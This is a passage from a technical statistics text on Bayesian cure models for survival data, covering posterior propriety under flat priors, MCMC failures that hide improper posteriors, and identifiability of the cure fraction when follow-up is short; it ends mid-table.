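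When the timing is known, the flat prior on log θ has only a modest effect on the estimate of π. For the five patients, the posterior mean of π is 0.58 under this prior and 0.53 under a uniform prior on π, and the likelihood peaks at 0.53. With fifty patients in the same pattern, the two posterior means are 0.539 and 0.533. The likelihood falls toward zero near π = 1 because some patients had events, and near π = 0 because patients spent time event-free, so the prior's infinite mass at the two ends has no lasting effect.

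### Other cure models

Yin and Ibrahim built a family that contains both standard models, by applying the Box–Cox transformation, a standard way of moving gradually from a linear to a logarithmic scale, to the survival function. In their family

S(t) = (1 − aθF(t))^(1/a).

When a = 1, this is the mixture model with cure fraction π = 1 − θ. As a approaches 0, the survival function approaches exp(−θF(t)), which is the promotion-time model. The model depends on the covariates through their weighted sum η, with θ = e^η/(1 + ae^η). The cure fraction is then (1 + ae^η)^(−1/a), so a larger η means a smaller cure fraction.

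A flat prior on the intercept gives a proper posterior only at a = 0. For any a above zero, aθ tends to 1 as η grows, and S(t) tends to (1 − F(t))^(1/a), which is positive as long as F(t) is below 1. The density at each event time also has a positive limit. The likelihood therefore levels off above zero as the cure fraction goes to zero, and its integral over the intercept diverges. This happens even at a = 0.01, where the survival curve is almost indistinguishable from a promotion-time curve for moderate θ. For a patient who is event-free at year 6, with F = 0.875, the limit is then 0.125^100, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which is tiny but still positive.

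Yin and Ibrahim's proper priors avoid the problem. For E1690, they limited the parameter *a* to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with equal prior probability, because a continuous prior made the computation unstable near zero. *Bayesian inference and cure rate modeling for event history data* (2023), which fits a wider family with continuous priors, mentions this choice as an exception. Yin and Ibrahim's posterior means average over *a*, which makes them hard to interpret. For a man of average age under observation, for example, an intercept of 0.526 means a cure fraction of 0.18 at *a* = 0 and 0.37 at *a* = 1.

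The data seldom settle which member of the family is right. Yin and Ibrahim say that most real applications contain little information about a, and their simulations bear this out. They generated data with a = 0.5 and repeated the exercise 500 times at each sample size. The average posterior probabilities were:

| Patients | a = 0 (promotion-time) | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 (true) | a = 0.75 | a = 1 (mixture) |
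|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

With 300 patients, the mixture model was twice as probable as the true value. Even with 2,000 patients, the true value had a probability of only about one half. Few melanoma trials are that large, so analysts will rarely be able to choose a model from fit alone.

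Cooner and colleagues (2007) varied the biology instead. As Kim and colleagues describe it, their model keeps the Poisson number of cells but lets the relapse come with a later activation than the first. If each of the N activations is equally likely to be the one that counts, the time to relapse is simply the activation time of a randomly chosen cell. The survival function is then

exp(−θ) + (1 − exp(−θ))(1 − F(t)),

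which is the mixture model with π = exp(−θ). As θ grows, this tends to 1 − F(t), the likelihood levels off, and the flat prior on log θ fails. Poisson cell counts and the logarithmic scale for θ are therefore not enough for propriety.

If relapse occurs only once every cell has activated, the survival function is 1 + exp(−θ) − exp(−θ(1 − F(t))). A larger θ then delays relapse. An event at t contributes θf(t)exp(−θ(1 − F(t))) to the likelihood, which tends to zero as θ approaches 0 or infinity. With F known, one event is enough for a flat prior on θ to give a proper posterior. At θ = 1.2 the cure fraction is 0.30 whichever activation causes relapse, but when F(t) = 0.5 the chance of being event-free at t is 0.55 if the first activation causes it, 0.65 if a random one does and 0.75 if the last one does.

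One more extension keeps the promotion-time form and changes F. Liu and Roy, in *Analysis of Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, let the logarithm of the activation time follow a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows hazards that rise and then fall. They fix its location and scale, give its shape parameter a uniform prior from −1 to 1, and prove propriety under a flat prior on the coefficients. Their conditions are full rank for the event covariates and event times that all exceed e, about 2.72, in whatever unit the data use. A death at one year fails this if the unit is years and passes if it is months. Since the scale is fixed, changing the unit also changes the model. (The proof's bound breaks down for some negative shape values, but the density vanishes there, so the conclusion appears to survive.)

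### Is propriety a reason to prefer the promotion-time model?

Many authors have seen a proper posterior as an advantage of the promotion-time model over the mixture model. Tong calls impropriety a "crucial drawback" of the mixture model, and Yin and Ibrahim, in *A General Class of Bayesian Survival Models*, call propriety a "solid feature" of the promotion-time model. Li and Lee (2017), in *A latent promotion time cure rate model using dependent tail-free mixtures*, add that an improper posterior gives no assurance that a simulation will converge. Hariharan and Sankaran (2024), in *A Bayesian promotion time cure model with current status data*, say that the promotion-time model "outperforms" the mixture model from a Bayesian perspective for this reason.

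Hariharan and Sankaran use normal priors for all their regression coefficients and timing parameters, and Li and Lee's priors are also proper. A theorem about improper priors doesn't help analysts who use proper ones.

A proper prior also removes the defect from the mixture model, and many working analyses rely on this. *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism*, where the event is a return to crime, puts normal priors on both sets of coefficients. The metastatic melanoma analysis in *A Bayesian hierarchical mixture cure modelling framework to utilize multiple survival datasets* uses a prior on timing that reflects an expectation that half of uncured patients will have died before 30 months. Chen, who co-authored the 1999 theorem, also co-authored Li and colleagues' 2024 paper, which treats the two models side by side.

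With exponential timing and at least one event, the two models differ in only one of four cases:

| Prior on cure | Prior on the rate λ | Mixture posterior | Promotion-time posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on logit π or log θ | Proper | Improper | Proper |
| Flat on logit π or log θ | 1/λ | Improper | Improper |
| Uniform on π | 1/λ | Proper | Proper |
| Uniform on π | Proper | Proper | Proper |

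In the mixture model, the third row follows because the likelihood factors for censored patients never exceed 1 and λ^(d−1) exp(−λ × sum of the event times) has a finite integral. The top row is the advertised advantage. It applies only when an analyst knows enough to state a proper prior on how fast cells activate but prefers not to state one on the share of patients cured, which clinicians usually find easier to judge.

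One weakness of the reply is that "proper" priors include the very wide normal priors that distort the mixture model's estimates. For anyone who still wants such priors on the cure coefficients, the promotion-time model is safer, as long as the prior on timing is not equally wide. In either model, it is better to choose a prior by what it implies for π.

The choice of model then depends on other things, such as whether proportional hazards are plausible and whether a treatment could change the cure fraction without changing the timing of the remaining relapses. Choosing a biological mechanism for its mathematical convenience is also risky. *Cure models with adaptive activation for modeling cancer survival* (2024), motivated by colon cancer and triple-negative breast cancer data, reports that models based on the first or the last activation can perform poorly when the assumed activation mechanism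 is wrong.

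## Fitting cure models by simulation, and how an improper posterior goes unnoticed

No formula gives the posterior of a realistic cure model, so analysts usually approximate it by simulation. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, generates a long sequence of parameter values. It draws each value at random from a distribution that depends on the previous value, chosen so that the share of the sequence in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. Gibbs sampling is a version that updates one group of unknowns at a time, drawing each group from its conditional distribution given the data and the current values of the other unknowns. When a conditional distribution has no standard form, the program can instead use a Metropolis step, which proposes a small change and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the posterior density at the new and old values.

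Neither kind of update requires the integral of prior times likelihood. This makes the methods practical, because the integral is usually too hard to compute, but it also means that a program will run and print estimates even when the integral is infinite.

### The sampler for the mixture model

The sums in the censored factors of the mixture likelihood would disappear if the analyst knew which patients were cured, so the sampler treats each censored patient's cure status as one more unknown. One sweep has three steps:

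1. Label each censored patient cured with probability π/(π + (1 − π)S_u(t)), and otherwise susceptible. Patients who had the event are always susceptible.
2. Draw a new π given the labels. If k of the n patients are cured and the prior is Beta(a, b), the new π comes from Beta(k + a, n − k + b).
3. Draw new latency parameters from the susceptible patients alone, as in an ordinary survival analysis.

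In the five-patient example, π is currently 0.48 and half of susceptible people die within two years. The patient who left at year 2 is labelled "cured" with probability 0.65, and each of the two survivors at year 6 with probability 0.88. If the survivors are labelled cured and the other patient susceptible, then under a uniform prior the sampler draws the new π from Beta(3, 4), which has a mean of 0.43. Two of the three susceptible patients died, and the three were observed for a total of six years. If the latency distribution is exponential and its rate λ has the prior exp(−λ), the sampler draws the new λ from a gamma distribution with mean 3/7, also 0.43 by coincidence. The next sweep starts from the new π and λ.

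With covariates, step 2 becomes a logistic regression on the labels and usually needs Metropolis steps. *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism* fits such a model to 3,068 men convicted of sexual crimes in England and Wales in 1973. After 10,000 discarded sweeps the chain ran for another 500,000, of which the analysis kept every hundredth. The only check on convergence was trace plots, which are graphs of the sampled values in order. (The paper's formula for the labels has the probability of being susceptible in the numerator where the probability of being cured belongs, which is probably a misprint.)

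The labels are also useful in themselves. *bayesCureRateModel* includes data on 1,500 first marriages, of which 482 had ended in divorce. Of the other 1,018, the fitted model classified 127 as marriages that would never end in divorce, using a method designed to keep the share of errors among those 127 to about 10%.

### The promotion-time version

In the promotion-time model, the unknown is N, the number of cells each patient had left after treatment. If a patient is still event-free at time t, any remaining cells must still be undetectable, and N has a Poisson distribution with mean θ(1 − F(t)). If a patient has an event at t, one cell caused it, so N is one plus a Poisson count with that same mean.

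Given the counts, a flat prior on log θ leads to a gamma distribution for θ, with shape equal to the total count and mean equal to that total divided by n. The sampler then updates the parameters of F and draws new counts. With the F used earlier for the five patients and θ at 0.63, the expected total is 3.14 cells. A total of that size gives the gamma distribution a mean of 3.14/5, or 0.63, the same as the current θ.

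The total count is never less than the number of events, so a single event is enough to keep the gamma distribution proper at every sweep.

### What happens when nobody is labelled cured

In the mixture model, a flat prior on the logit of π is a Beta(0, 0) prior on π, so step 2 draws π from Beta(k, n − k). If the data include at least one event, this distribution is proper unless k = 0, when it has infinite mass near π = 0. A program that replaces the improper distribution with its limit sets π to exactly 0. The next sweep then labels every censored patient susceptible again, so π stays at 0 in every later sweep.

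How soon this happens depends on the data. If 110 censored patients are each 90% likely to be cured, a sweep gives k = 0 with probability 0.1^110, or 10⁻¹¹⁰, so no run would ever show it. With 20 censored patients, each 20% likely to be cured, the probability is 0.8^20, about 1%, and the chain would probably stick within a few hundred sweeps.

These figures assume fixed probabilities, but in a real run π varies, and a series of low draws makes k = 0 much more likely. For the five patients, with the latency distribution known, a chain that starts with all three censored patients labelled cured takes about 19 sweeps on average to reach k = 0. For fifty patients in the same pattern, the chance of reaching k = 0 in any one sweep is about 10⁻²³ when π is 0.48. The average wait is much shorter than that chance implies, because the chain sometimes moves gradually to smaller values of π, but it is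 still about 400 million sweeps, hundreds of times longer than most published runs.

So the failure is hardest to notice in large trials with a clear plateau. For the fifty patients, the output would look like a well-behaved posterior centred near π = 0.48, and an analyst with a uniform prior would get nearly the same numbers. The estimates may do little practical harm, but they describe only the part of the parameter space that the chain covered. The posterior the analyst wrote down does not exist, and a long enough run would end at π = 0.

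A sampler that updates the logit by Metropolis steps keeps moving instead of getting stuck at a point. Once the logit is negative enough, the likelihood is flat and the chain accepts nearly every proposal in either direction. With steps of about one unit, 10,000 sweeps would typically take the logit to around −100. A trace plot would show this clearly, but only if the chain reached the flat region.

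### Proper conditionals, improper posterior

One of the mixture model's conditional distributions is improper at k = 0, so checking the conditionals reveals the problem. Other models can have proper conditionals everywhere and still have an improper posterior. *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling* (Hobert and Casella, 1996) gives the general result.

Their main example is a model for grouped measurements in which each group has a random offset with variance σ². A common prior for σ² was 1/σ². With this prior, every step of the Gibbs sampler draws from a proper normal or inverse gamma distribution, even though the posterior is improper, as Hill showed in 1965. The cause is much the same as in the cure model. As σ² goes to zero, the likelihood levels off at its value for a model with no group differences, and the prior has infinite mass near zero.

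Hobert and Casella proved that a Gibbs chain for an improper posterior cannot converge in the usual sense, but showed that its output may still look "perfectly reasonable". They found several published analyses with this fault. Wang, Rutledge and Gianola, in a 1993 study of animal breeding, knew that their posterior was improper, ran the sampler anyway and saw no sign of trouble. A year later the same team recommended flat priors on the variances instead, but did not prove that these give a proper posterior, and in a balanced design with three groups they do not.

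The promotion-time model gives an equally simple example. Suppose F is exponential with rate λ, and we combine a flat prior on log θ with the prior 1/λ. Given the counts, θ has the gamma distribution described above, and λ has a gamma distribution with shape d and mean d divided by the sum of N × t over all patients. Both distributions are proper at every sweep if anyone has had the event, so there is no state like k = 0 to find. Yet the posterior is improper, because the likelihood levels off as λ falls and θ rises to compensate.

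For the five patients, a long run would probably reveal that the posterior is improper, because θ would sometimes climb into the hundreds while λ shrank. In a large trial with a long plateau, the chain could stay near the likelihood's peak for any practical run length.

Comparing several chains does not reliably reveal an improper posterior. The usual measure, the potential scale reduction factor, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and analysts read values near 1 as agreement. Chains that all stay around the same peak will give a value near 1 even if the posterior has infinite mass somewhere else.

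### Current methods and their priors

The mixture model sampler in *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (Kızılaslan and Vitelli, 2025) appears to have this fault. The model lets the event rate among susceptible patients change between time intervals and shrinks the regression coefficients towards zero. The coefficients have normal priors whose variances share a common factor σ², which has the prior 1/σ².

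With p coefficients, integrating out σ² leaves a prior density that grows like r^(−p) near zero, where r is the distance of the coefficients from zero. A thin shell at distance r has a volume proportional to r^(p−1). The prior mass near zero is therefore the integral of 1/r, which is infinite. The likelihood is positive when all the coefficients are zero, so the posterior is improper. (The prior comes from a method for linear regression, where σ² is also the variance of the measurement error and the data keep it away from zero.)

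Nothing in the reported output shows that the posterior is improper. Kızılaslan and Vitelli ran three chains of 15,000 sweeps on each simulated dataset and found scale reduction factors generally around 1.00. They also fitted a version in Stan with a proper prior on σ², uniform from 0 to 1,000. In a simulation with 300 patients, the intercept had a true value of 0.4, and its average estimate was 0.407 from their own sampler and 0.404 from Stan. The next coefficient had a true value of 0.5, and the averages were 0.418 and 0.411.

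The agreement makes sense because the infinite mass lies where all the coefficients are close to zero together, and the simulated data kept the chains away from that region, which real data may not do. The timing coefficients have the same kind of prior, and the same problem occurs where no covariate affects timing, which is often plausible.

*bayesCureRateModel* uses proper priors throughout, which avoids an improper posterior. However, the posterior in its broad family of cure models can have several peaks, and *Bayesian inference and cure rate modeling for event history data* reports that an ordinary chain rarely crosses the low-density regions between them. The package therefore runs extra "heated" chains, each targeting the posterior raised to a power below 1, which flattens it. The chains occasionally swap positions so that the main one can reach other peaks.

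Heating would also make an improper posterior easier to notice. With four chains, the package's lowest default power is 0.36. For the fifty patients with known latency, this power reduces the likelihood ratio between the peak and the left tail from 650 million to about 1,500, so under a flat prior the hottest chain would reach the tail far sooner than the main one.

Other methods cut down on simulation or avoid it. Lázaro, Armero and Gómez-Rubio (2018), in *Approximate Bayesian inference for mixture cure models*, keep the random labels but replace the other draws with a fast deterministic approximation, the integrated nested Laplace approximation. They applied it to relapse-free survival in E1684, using 500 iterations, and compared it with three ordinary chains of 100,000 each. For men of average age, the estimated cure fraction was 0.24 under observation and 0.36 on interferon, against 0.23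 and 0.35 from the ordinary chains. (The ordinary chains still took slightly less computing time.)

Gressani, Faes and Hens (2021), in *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model*, avoid random draws. They model the event rate as a smooth curve and approximate the posterior by a normal distribution centred on its peak, with a spread that depends on how sharply the posterior curves there. This takes seconds, but it cannot reveal an improper posterior because it uses only the posterior's shape near the peak. For the five patients with known latency and a flat prior on the logit, the same kind of approximation gives a plausible-looking cure fraction of 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.89, even though the posterior is improper.

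Most of these methods use proper but very wide priors. The table shows what each prior implies for a patient whose covariates are all zero, so that only the intercept matters.

| Method | Prior on the intercept | Prior probability that π is below 1% or above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Heated chains, promotion-time case | Normal on log θ, standard deviation 10 | 76% |
| Nested Laplace approximation | Normal on the logit, standard deviation 32 | 88% |
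| Laplacian-P-splines | Normal on the logit, standard deviation 1,000 | 99.6% |
| Semiparametric sampler with 1/σ² | Improper | Undefined |

The 76% in the top row splits unevenly into 44% on cure fractions below 1% and 32% on those above 99%. E1684 has enough relapses and a long enough plateau for the data to outweigh priors like these. The data from a smaller or shorter study may not, and the software will give no warning if they don't.

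### Checks that work

An analyst who wants to use an improper prior has to prove that the posterior is proper before running a simulation. Hobert and Casella reach the same conclusion, and for their class of models they reduce most of the proof to calculating the rank of a matrix. In a cure model, a good start is to check whether the likelihood levels off above zero as the parameters approach their limits. If it does so in a region where the prior has infinite mass, the posterior is improper. The check has to include limits in which two parameters move together, because that is how the posterior becomes improper in the promotion-time model under the prior 1/λ. Even if no such region is found, proving that the posterior is proper still requires a bound on the whole integral.

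For the linear models that Hobert and Casella studied, proving that the posterior is proper also helps to show that the sampler converges fast enough for its standard errors to be valid. *Convergence analysis of the Gibbs sampler for Bayesian general linear mixed models* (Román and Hobert, 2012) gives a condition for this convergence that is only slightly stronger than the condition for propriety. The result does not cover cure models.

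With a proper prior, the analyst doesn't need to prove that the posterior is proper, but should still simulate from the prior before fitting. This means drawing the coefficients a thousand times, converting each draw to a cure fraction and plotting the results. With a very wide normal prior on the logit, nearly all the cure fractions would be close to 0 or 1. The check takes a minute and also catches improper priors, because a program cannot draw from them.

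Refitting with wider priors shows how much the estimate depends on the prior's width. The estimate for the five patients would fail this check, because it collapsed when the prior standard deviation on the logit rose from 10 to 100. If the estimate keeps moving each time the prior widens, the posterior may have no proper limit.

A stable estimate is reassuring only if the chain could have reached the troublesome region, so at least one chain should start there. In the mixture model, that chain starts with every censored patient labelled susceptible. Under a flat prior on the logit, the sampler then fails on its first draw of π, however large the trial. Under a proper prior it should recover, and the speed of recovery is informative. For the five patients with known latency, a chain at k = 0 has a 70% chance of leaving at the next sweep if the prior on π is uniform. Under Beta(0.01, 0.01),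 which is barely proper, the chance falls to 1.5%, so the chain stays at k = 0 for about 65 sweeps at a time.

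## What short follow-up reveals about the cure fraction

A posterior can pass all these checks and still mostly reflect the prior. This happens when a study ends too early for its data to distinguish a high cure fraction from slow events among susceptible people.

### Cure or slow timing

Suppose the latency distribution is exponential with rate λ, so that S_u(t) = exp(−λt). When λt is small, exp(−λt) is close to 1 − λt, and therefore

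S(t) = π + (1 − π)exp(−λt) ≈ 1 − (1 − π)λt.

Early in follow-up, the curve depends on π and λ almost entirely through the product (1 − π)λ, so halving the susceptible share and doubling the event rate among susceptible people leaves the curve nearly unchanged.

Take 100 patients followed for one year, of whom 10 have the event. Any pair of values with (1 − π)(1 − exp(−λ)) = 0.1 predicts exactly that count. Three such pairs give these percentages of patients still event-free:

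| Cure fraction | λ per year | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 90% | 82% | 70% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.693 | 90% | 85% | 81% | 80% |

With 100 patients, the standard error of the two-year figure is about four percentage points, so the rows are hard to tell apart even after two years. After four years the bottom row can be distinguished from the others, but the first two still differ by only about one standard error.

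The dates of the ten events add little. The expected number of events in the first six months is 5.1, 5.3 and 5.9 for the three rows, and chance alone moves that number by about 1.6 in either direction. The study would need about 1,900 patients for the gap between the first and last rows to reach two standard errors, and about 46,000 for the gap between the first two. Even then, the comparison would assume that the latency distribution is exactly exponential. With π = 0.5, the hazard in the whole population falls by 11% over the year as susceptible people have the event. A population with no cured members would produce the same data if its hazard fell by 11% for some other reason.

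Farewell (1986), in *Mixture models in survival analysis*, recommended looking at the likelihood function itself, which is good advice here. If the ten events occur half a year after the start on average, and λ takes its matching value in each row, the likelihoods of the three rows are in the ratio 1 to 0.98 to 0.82. The likelihood has a maximum, but is so flat that the maximum gives almost no information about the cure fraction. Maller and colleagues call this flatness "near non-identifiability".

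The promotion-time model has the same trade-off, between θ and λ. In simulations with 300 patients, *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* handles short follow-up by letting one covariate affect only the cure fraction and another only the timing. Even with that restriction, the model overestimated the covariate's effect on timing among susceptible patients when follow-up was very short.

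### Upper and lower limits

The data do rule out some values. Write τ for the end of follow-up. Since S(τ) = π + (1 − π)S_u(τ), and the second term cannot be negative, π can be no larger than S(τ). In the example the upper limit is 0.90, or 0.95 after allowing for sampling error in 100 patients. (If nobody has had the event, S(τ) is 1 and there is no upper limit short of 1. A single event that has not happened yet is in that position.)

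There is no matching lower limit. Choose any π from 0 to S(τ) and set

S_u(t) = (S(t) − π)/(1 − π)

for every t up to τ. This starts at 1, never rises and stays at or above zero, so it is the first part of a valid latency distribution, and it can fall to zero after τ in any way at all. Every such π reproduces the observed curve exactly. Infinitely many patients would fix the curve up to τ and leave the whole range from 0 to S(τ) open.

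To get a lower limit, the analyst has to assume something about timing. Let q be the share of susceptible people who have the event by τ. Then 1 − S(τ) = (1 − π)q, so anyone prepared to assume that q is at least q₀ can conclude that

π ≥ 1 − (1 − S(τ))/q₀.

With S(τ) = 0.90, π is at least 0.8 if at least half of susceptible people have the event within the year. If at least a fifth do, π is at least 0.5, and if at least a tenth do, the lower bound is zero.

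Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018), assume instead that the tail of the latency distribution follows a power law in time. The drop in survival over each doubling of time is then a constant fraction of the drop before it. If survival is 0.70 at two years, 0.50 at four and 0.40 at eight, the last two drops are 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining drops are then 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which total 0.10, so the estimated cure fraction is 0.30 instead of 0.40. The method works only if the survival curve has started to flatten. In the one-year example, with evenly spread events, about 2.5 patients have the event between months three and six and 5 between months six and twelve. Because the drops are growing, the extrapolation gives no usable answer.

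### Identifiability and sufficient follow-up

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions for the data. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) separates two versions of this for cure models. The first requires that the complete survival curve, out to infinite time, determine π and S_u. Mixture models with Weibull, log-logistic, gamma or log-normal latency meet this requirement. The second requires that the data a study can actually collect determine them, so whether it holds depends on how long the study lasts.

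The usual condition for the second version is sufficient follow-up, which means that the longest possible follow-up is at least as long as the latest time at which a susceptible person could have the event. As the sample grows, the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve approaches the cure fraction if this condition holds and a higher value if it fails. *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data* (November 2026) still has to assume the condition, with a known cutoff time, to identify the cure fraction.

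Exponential and Weibull latency distributions never strictly satisfy the condition, because they allow events at any time. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues treat the condition as necessary for estimation, which is too strong for a fully specified parametric model. If event times among uncured patients were exactly exponential, π could be estimated from one year of follow-up with enough patients, using the slight bend in the curve. But that estimate would depend on the assumed shape, which could not be checked against the data beyond τ.

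The follow-up required varies widely between diseases. Maller and colleagues cite Tai and colleagues (2005), who used American cancer registries to look for the time by which fewer than 2.25% of the patients who would die of their cancer were still alive. It ranged from 2.6 years for cancer of the pancreas to 25.2 years for cancer of the salivary gland. For breast and thyroid cancer, more than two decades of records were not enough. The custom of calling patients cured after five years is therefore not a reliable guide to sufficient follow-up.

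### Tests for sufficient follow-up

Maller and Zhou proposed the first tests for sufficient follow-up in the 1990s. If susceptible people are still having events when a study ends, the last event in a large sample will come very close to the last observation. A long gap between the two is therefore evidence that the events have stopped. In the version that Maller and colleagues now recommend, the analyst measures the gap, marks off the same length of time before the last event, and counts the other events in that window. If follow-up is insufficient and censoring times are spread evenly near the end, the chance of counting k or more approaches (3/4)^k in large samples. The analyst therefore rejects insufficient follow-up at roughly the 5% level if the count is ten or more.

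Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply this to one arm of S1203, a randomised trial in acute myeloid leukaemia, where the event was death, relapse or failure to reach remission. The arm had 261 patients and 174 events. The last event came at 4.60 years and the last observation at 7.28 years, a gap of 2.68 years. The window from 1.9 to 4.6 years contained 19 events, so follow-up was sufficient by this test. The one-year example could not pass, because it has only ten events and Maller and colleagues leave out the last one, so the count cannot exceed nine.

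A second method, by Selukar and Othus, fits a parametric cure model and divides the estimated S_u(τ) by the estimated S(τ). It accepts a cure model if this ratio is below 0.05 and the cure fraction is above 0.025. For the leukaemia arm, a Weibull model estimates a cure fraction of 0.322, with 0.2% of susceptible patients still event-free at 7.28 years, so the ratio is 0.002/0.323 = 0.006. In the one-year example, the row with π = 0.8 has a ratio of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the other two rows have higher ratios.

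Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, review evidence that the original version of these tests too often finds follow-up sufficient when it is not, and that its result can change back and forth as a study gets longer. Xie and colleagues found in simulations that the newer version also exceeded its stated error rate, and they reversed the test so that it assumes follow-up is sufficient unless the data show otherwise. Yuen and Musta consider this reasonable when medical knowledge already suggests that follow-up is sufficient. Otherwise they prefer to assume it is insufficient, because wrongly assuming a complete plateau does more harm than waiting. In a study as small as the one-year example, a test that assumes sufficiency would probably not reject it, simply because there are too few data.

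Yuen and Musta also relax the condition. They call follow-up practically sufficient if less than a small share of susceptible people, such as 1%, have yet to have the event. Their test requires the analyst to choose a time after which the event is almost impossible, and to assume that events do not become more frequent late on. If 1% or more of susceptible people have yet to have the event, and they must have it before the chosen time, then the frequency of events at the end of follow-up cannot be below a certain minimum. An estimated frequency clearly below that minimum is evidence that follow-up is practically sufficient. The minimum can be very small. For the leukaemia arm, with 20 years as the chosen time, it is about one event every seven years among all 261 patients.

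Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, compare the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve with the cure fraction from a fitted parametric model. If the curve ends clearly above the cure fraction, it still has further to fall. In the leukaemia arm, the two figures are 0.327 and 0.322. They also calculate how much longer a study should run. With exponential latency, 1% of susceptible people remain event-free at time 4.6/λ, which is 44, 21 and 7 years for the three rows of the one-year example. We cannot tell from the data which row is correct, so the planned length of follow-up has to come from medical knowledge.

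Follow-up can appear sufficient in a pooled sample but be too short for a group within it, as *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out. Suppose one hospital follows patients for ten years and sees all its relapses within five. Another treats a different kind of patient, who can relapse up to year eight, but follows them for only three years. In the pooled data the longest follow-up, ten years, exceeds the latest possible relapse, yet the second hospital's cure fraction is not identified. The quality of follow-up matters too. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study of 48 patients with at most 1.6 years of observation, in which the full data gave little support for a cure model. When they cut the data at one year, where active monitoring had stopped, the remaining data did support one, though it is hard to put much trust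 in a plateau that appears when data are removed.

### When an early analysis goes wrong

Farewell gave the 1986 paper the subtitle "Are they worth the risk?" Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, cite it for the warning that nobody should use cure models indiscriminately. They accept such a model under these conditions:

- There is good empirical and biological evidence that some people are not susceptible.
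- Follow-up is long and the sample is large.
- Few patients are lost to follow-up during the period when events can still happen.

Sy and Taylor's application meets the biological condition well, because radiation can kill every cancer cell in a tonsil tumour and recurrences fall within a known window of time. They stabilise their estimates by forcing S_u to zero at the last observed event, which classifies everyone censored later as cured. This does little harm after a long plateau, but in the one-year example it would give an estimated cure fraction of 0.90, which is the upper limit.

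Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues (2021), in *The Extrapolation Performance of Survival Models for Data With a Cure Fraction*, simulated patients with a true cure fraction of 25% to test the effect of analysing data early. They stopped follow-up at two, four or eight years and fitted five cure models to 200 datasets in each setting. About 53% of uncured patients were still alive at two years, 15% at four and 0.3% at eight.

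With two years of data, four of the models overestimated the cure fraction, with average estimates between 30% and 45%. The fifth wrongly assumed log-normal timing and underestimated it. The upper limit of 64%, the share of all patients still alive at two years, did not help in choosing among the models. Even the Weibull model, which had the correct form, predicted later death rates poorly.

In the same simulations, lengthening follow-up improved the Weibull model more than adding patients did. With the shortest follow-up, going from 100 to 600 patients cut the mean squared error of the log hazard from 1.73 to 0.84. Keeping 100 patients and moving to the middle length of follow-up cut it to 0.34. Kearns and colleagues also found that good predictions of the hazard did not require a good estimate of π, because different pairs of cure fraction and timing can produce nearly the same curve. A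 model can therefore forecast deaths well over the next few years and still give a poor estimate of how many patients are cured.

In *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up* (2020), Othus and colleagues fitted mixture cure models to data from six leukaemia trials, first using the data available when each trial's results were unblinded and then using a later dataset with more follow-up. The early estimate of mean survival was higher than the later one in four trials, lower in one, and similar in one.

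Small errors in π can produce large errors in mean survival. If cured patients live another 30 years on average and the others two, raising the cure fraction from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 2.8 years to the mean. Early estimates would tend to be too high if analysts read an unfinished plateau as a cure fraction, and most of the simulated models did overestimate it. But six trials are too few to establish the direction of the bias. If early estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of the five that changed would be too high about 19% of the time. Kearns and colleagues also cite a case study by Grant and colleagues in which the true cure fraction was 40% and models fitted to 40 months of data underestimated it, despite fitting those months well. An analyst therefore cannot correct an early estimate by lowering it by a standard amount.

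### What a prior does and does not add

When the data can only narrow a parameter to a set of values, known as partial identification, a proper prior still gives a proper posterior. In the one-year example, the set for π runs from 0 to 0.90. *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models* (July 2026) shows that survival up to the end of follow-up is identifiable under ordinary assumptions, but identifying the difference in cure rates between two treatments requires follow-up to reach the last possible event among susceptible patients.

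In ordinary models, more data gradually remove the prior's influence, but under partial identification they remove only part of it. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) gives the general result that the data locate the set of parameter values consistent with them, and the prior determines how probability is spread within that set. Gustafson, in *On the behaviour of Bayesian credible intervals in partially identified models*, notes that a credible interval (a range holding a stated share of the posterior) then keeps a positive width even as the sample grows without limit.

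In the one-year example, adding patients barely narrows the posterior for π. If the analyst knows only the number of events by the end of the year and gives π and q independent uniform priors, the likelihood depends only on the product (1 − π)q. With 10 events among 100 patients, the posterior mean of π is 0.607 and its standard deviation is 0.251. With unlimited patients and exactly 10% having the event, the product is known to be 0.1, but 1 − π can still lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1, with a density proportional to 1/(1 − π). The posterior mean of π is then 0.609 and its standard deviation is 0.249.

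Changing the prior on timing has a far larger effect. In the next table, the prior on π is still uniform and the number of patients is still unlimited. Only the prior on q, the share of susceptible people who have the event in the first year, changes. The data come from a population with a true π of 0.5 and a true λ of 0.223. Because timing is exponential, each prior on q also determines the prior on the share of susceptible people who have the event by any later year. The analyst again sees only the number of events by the end of follow-up.

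| Prior on q | Prior mean of q | Mean π after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
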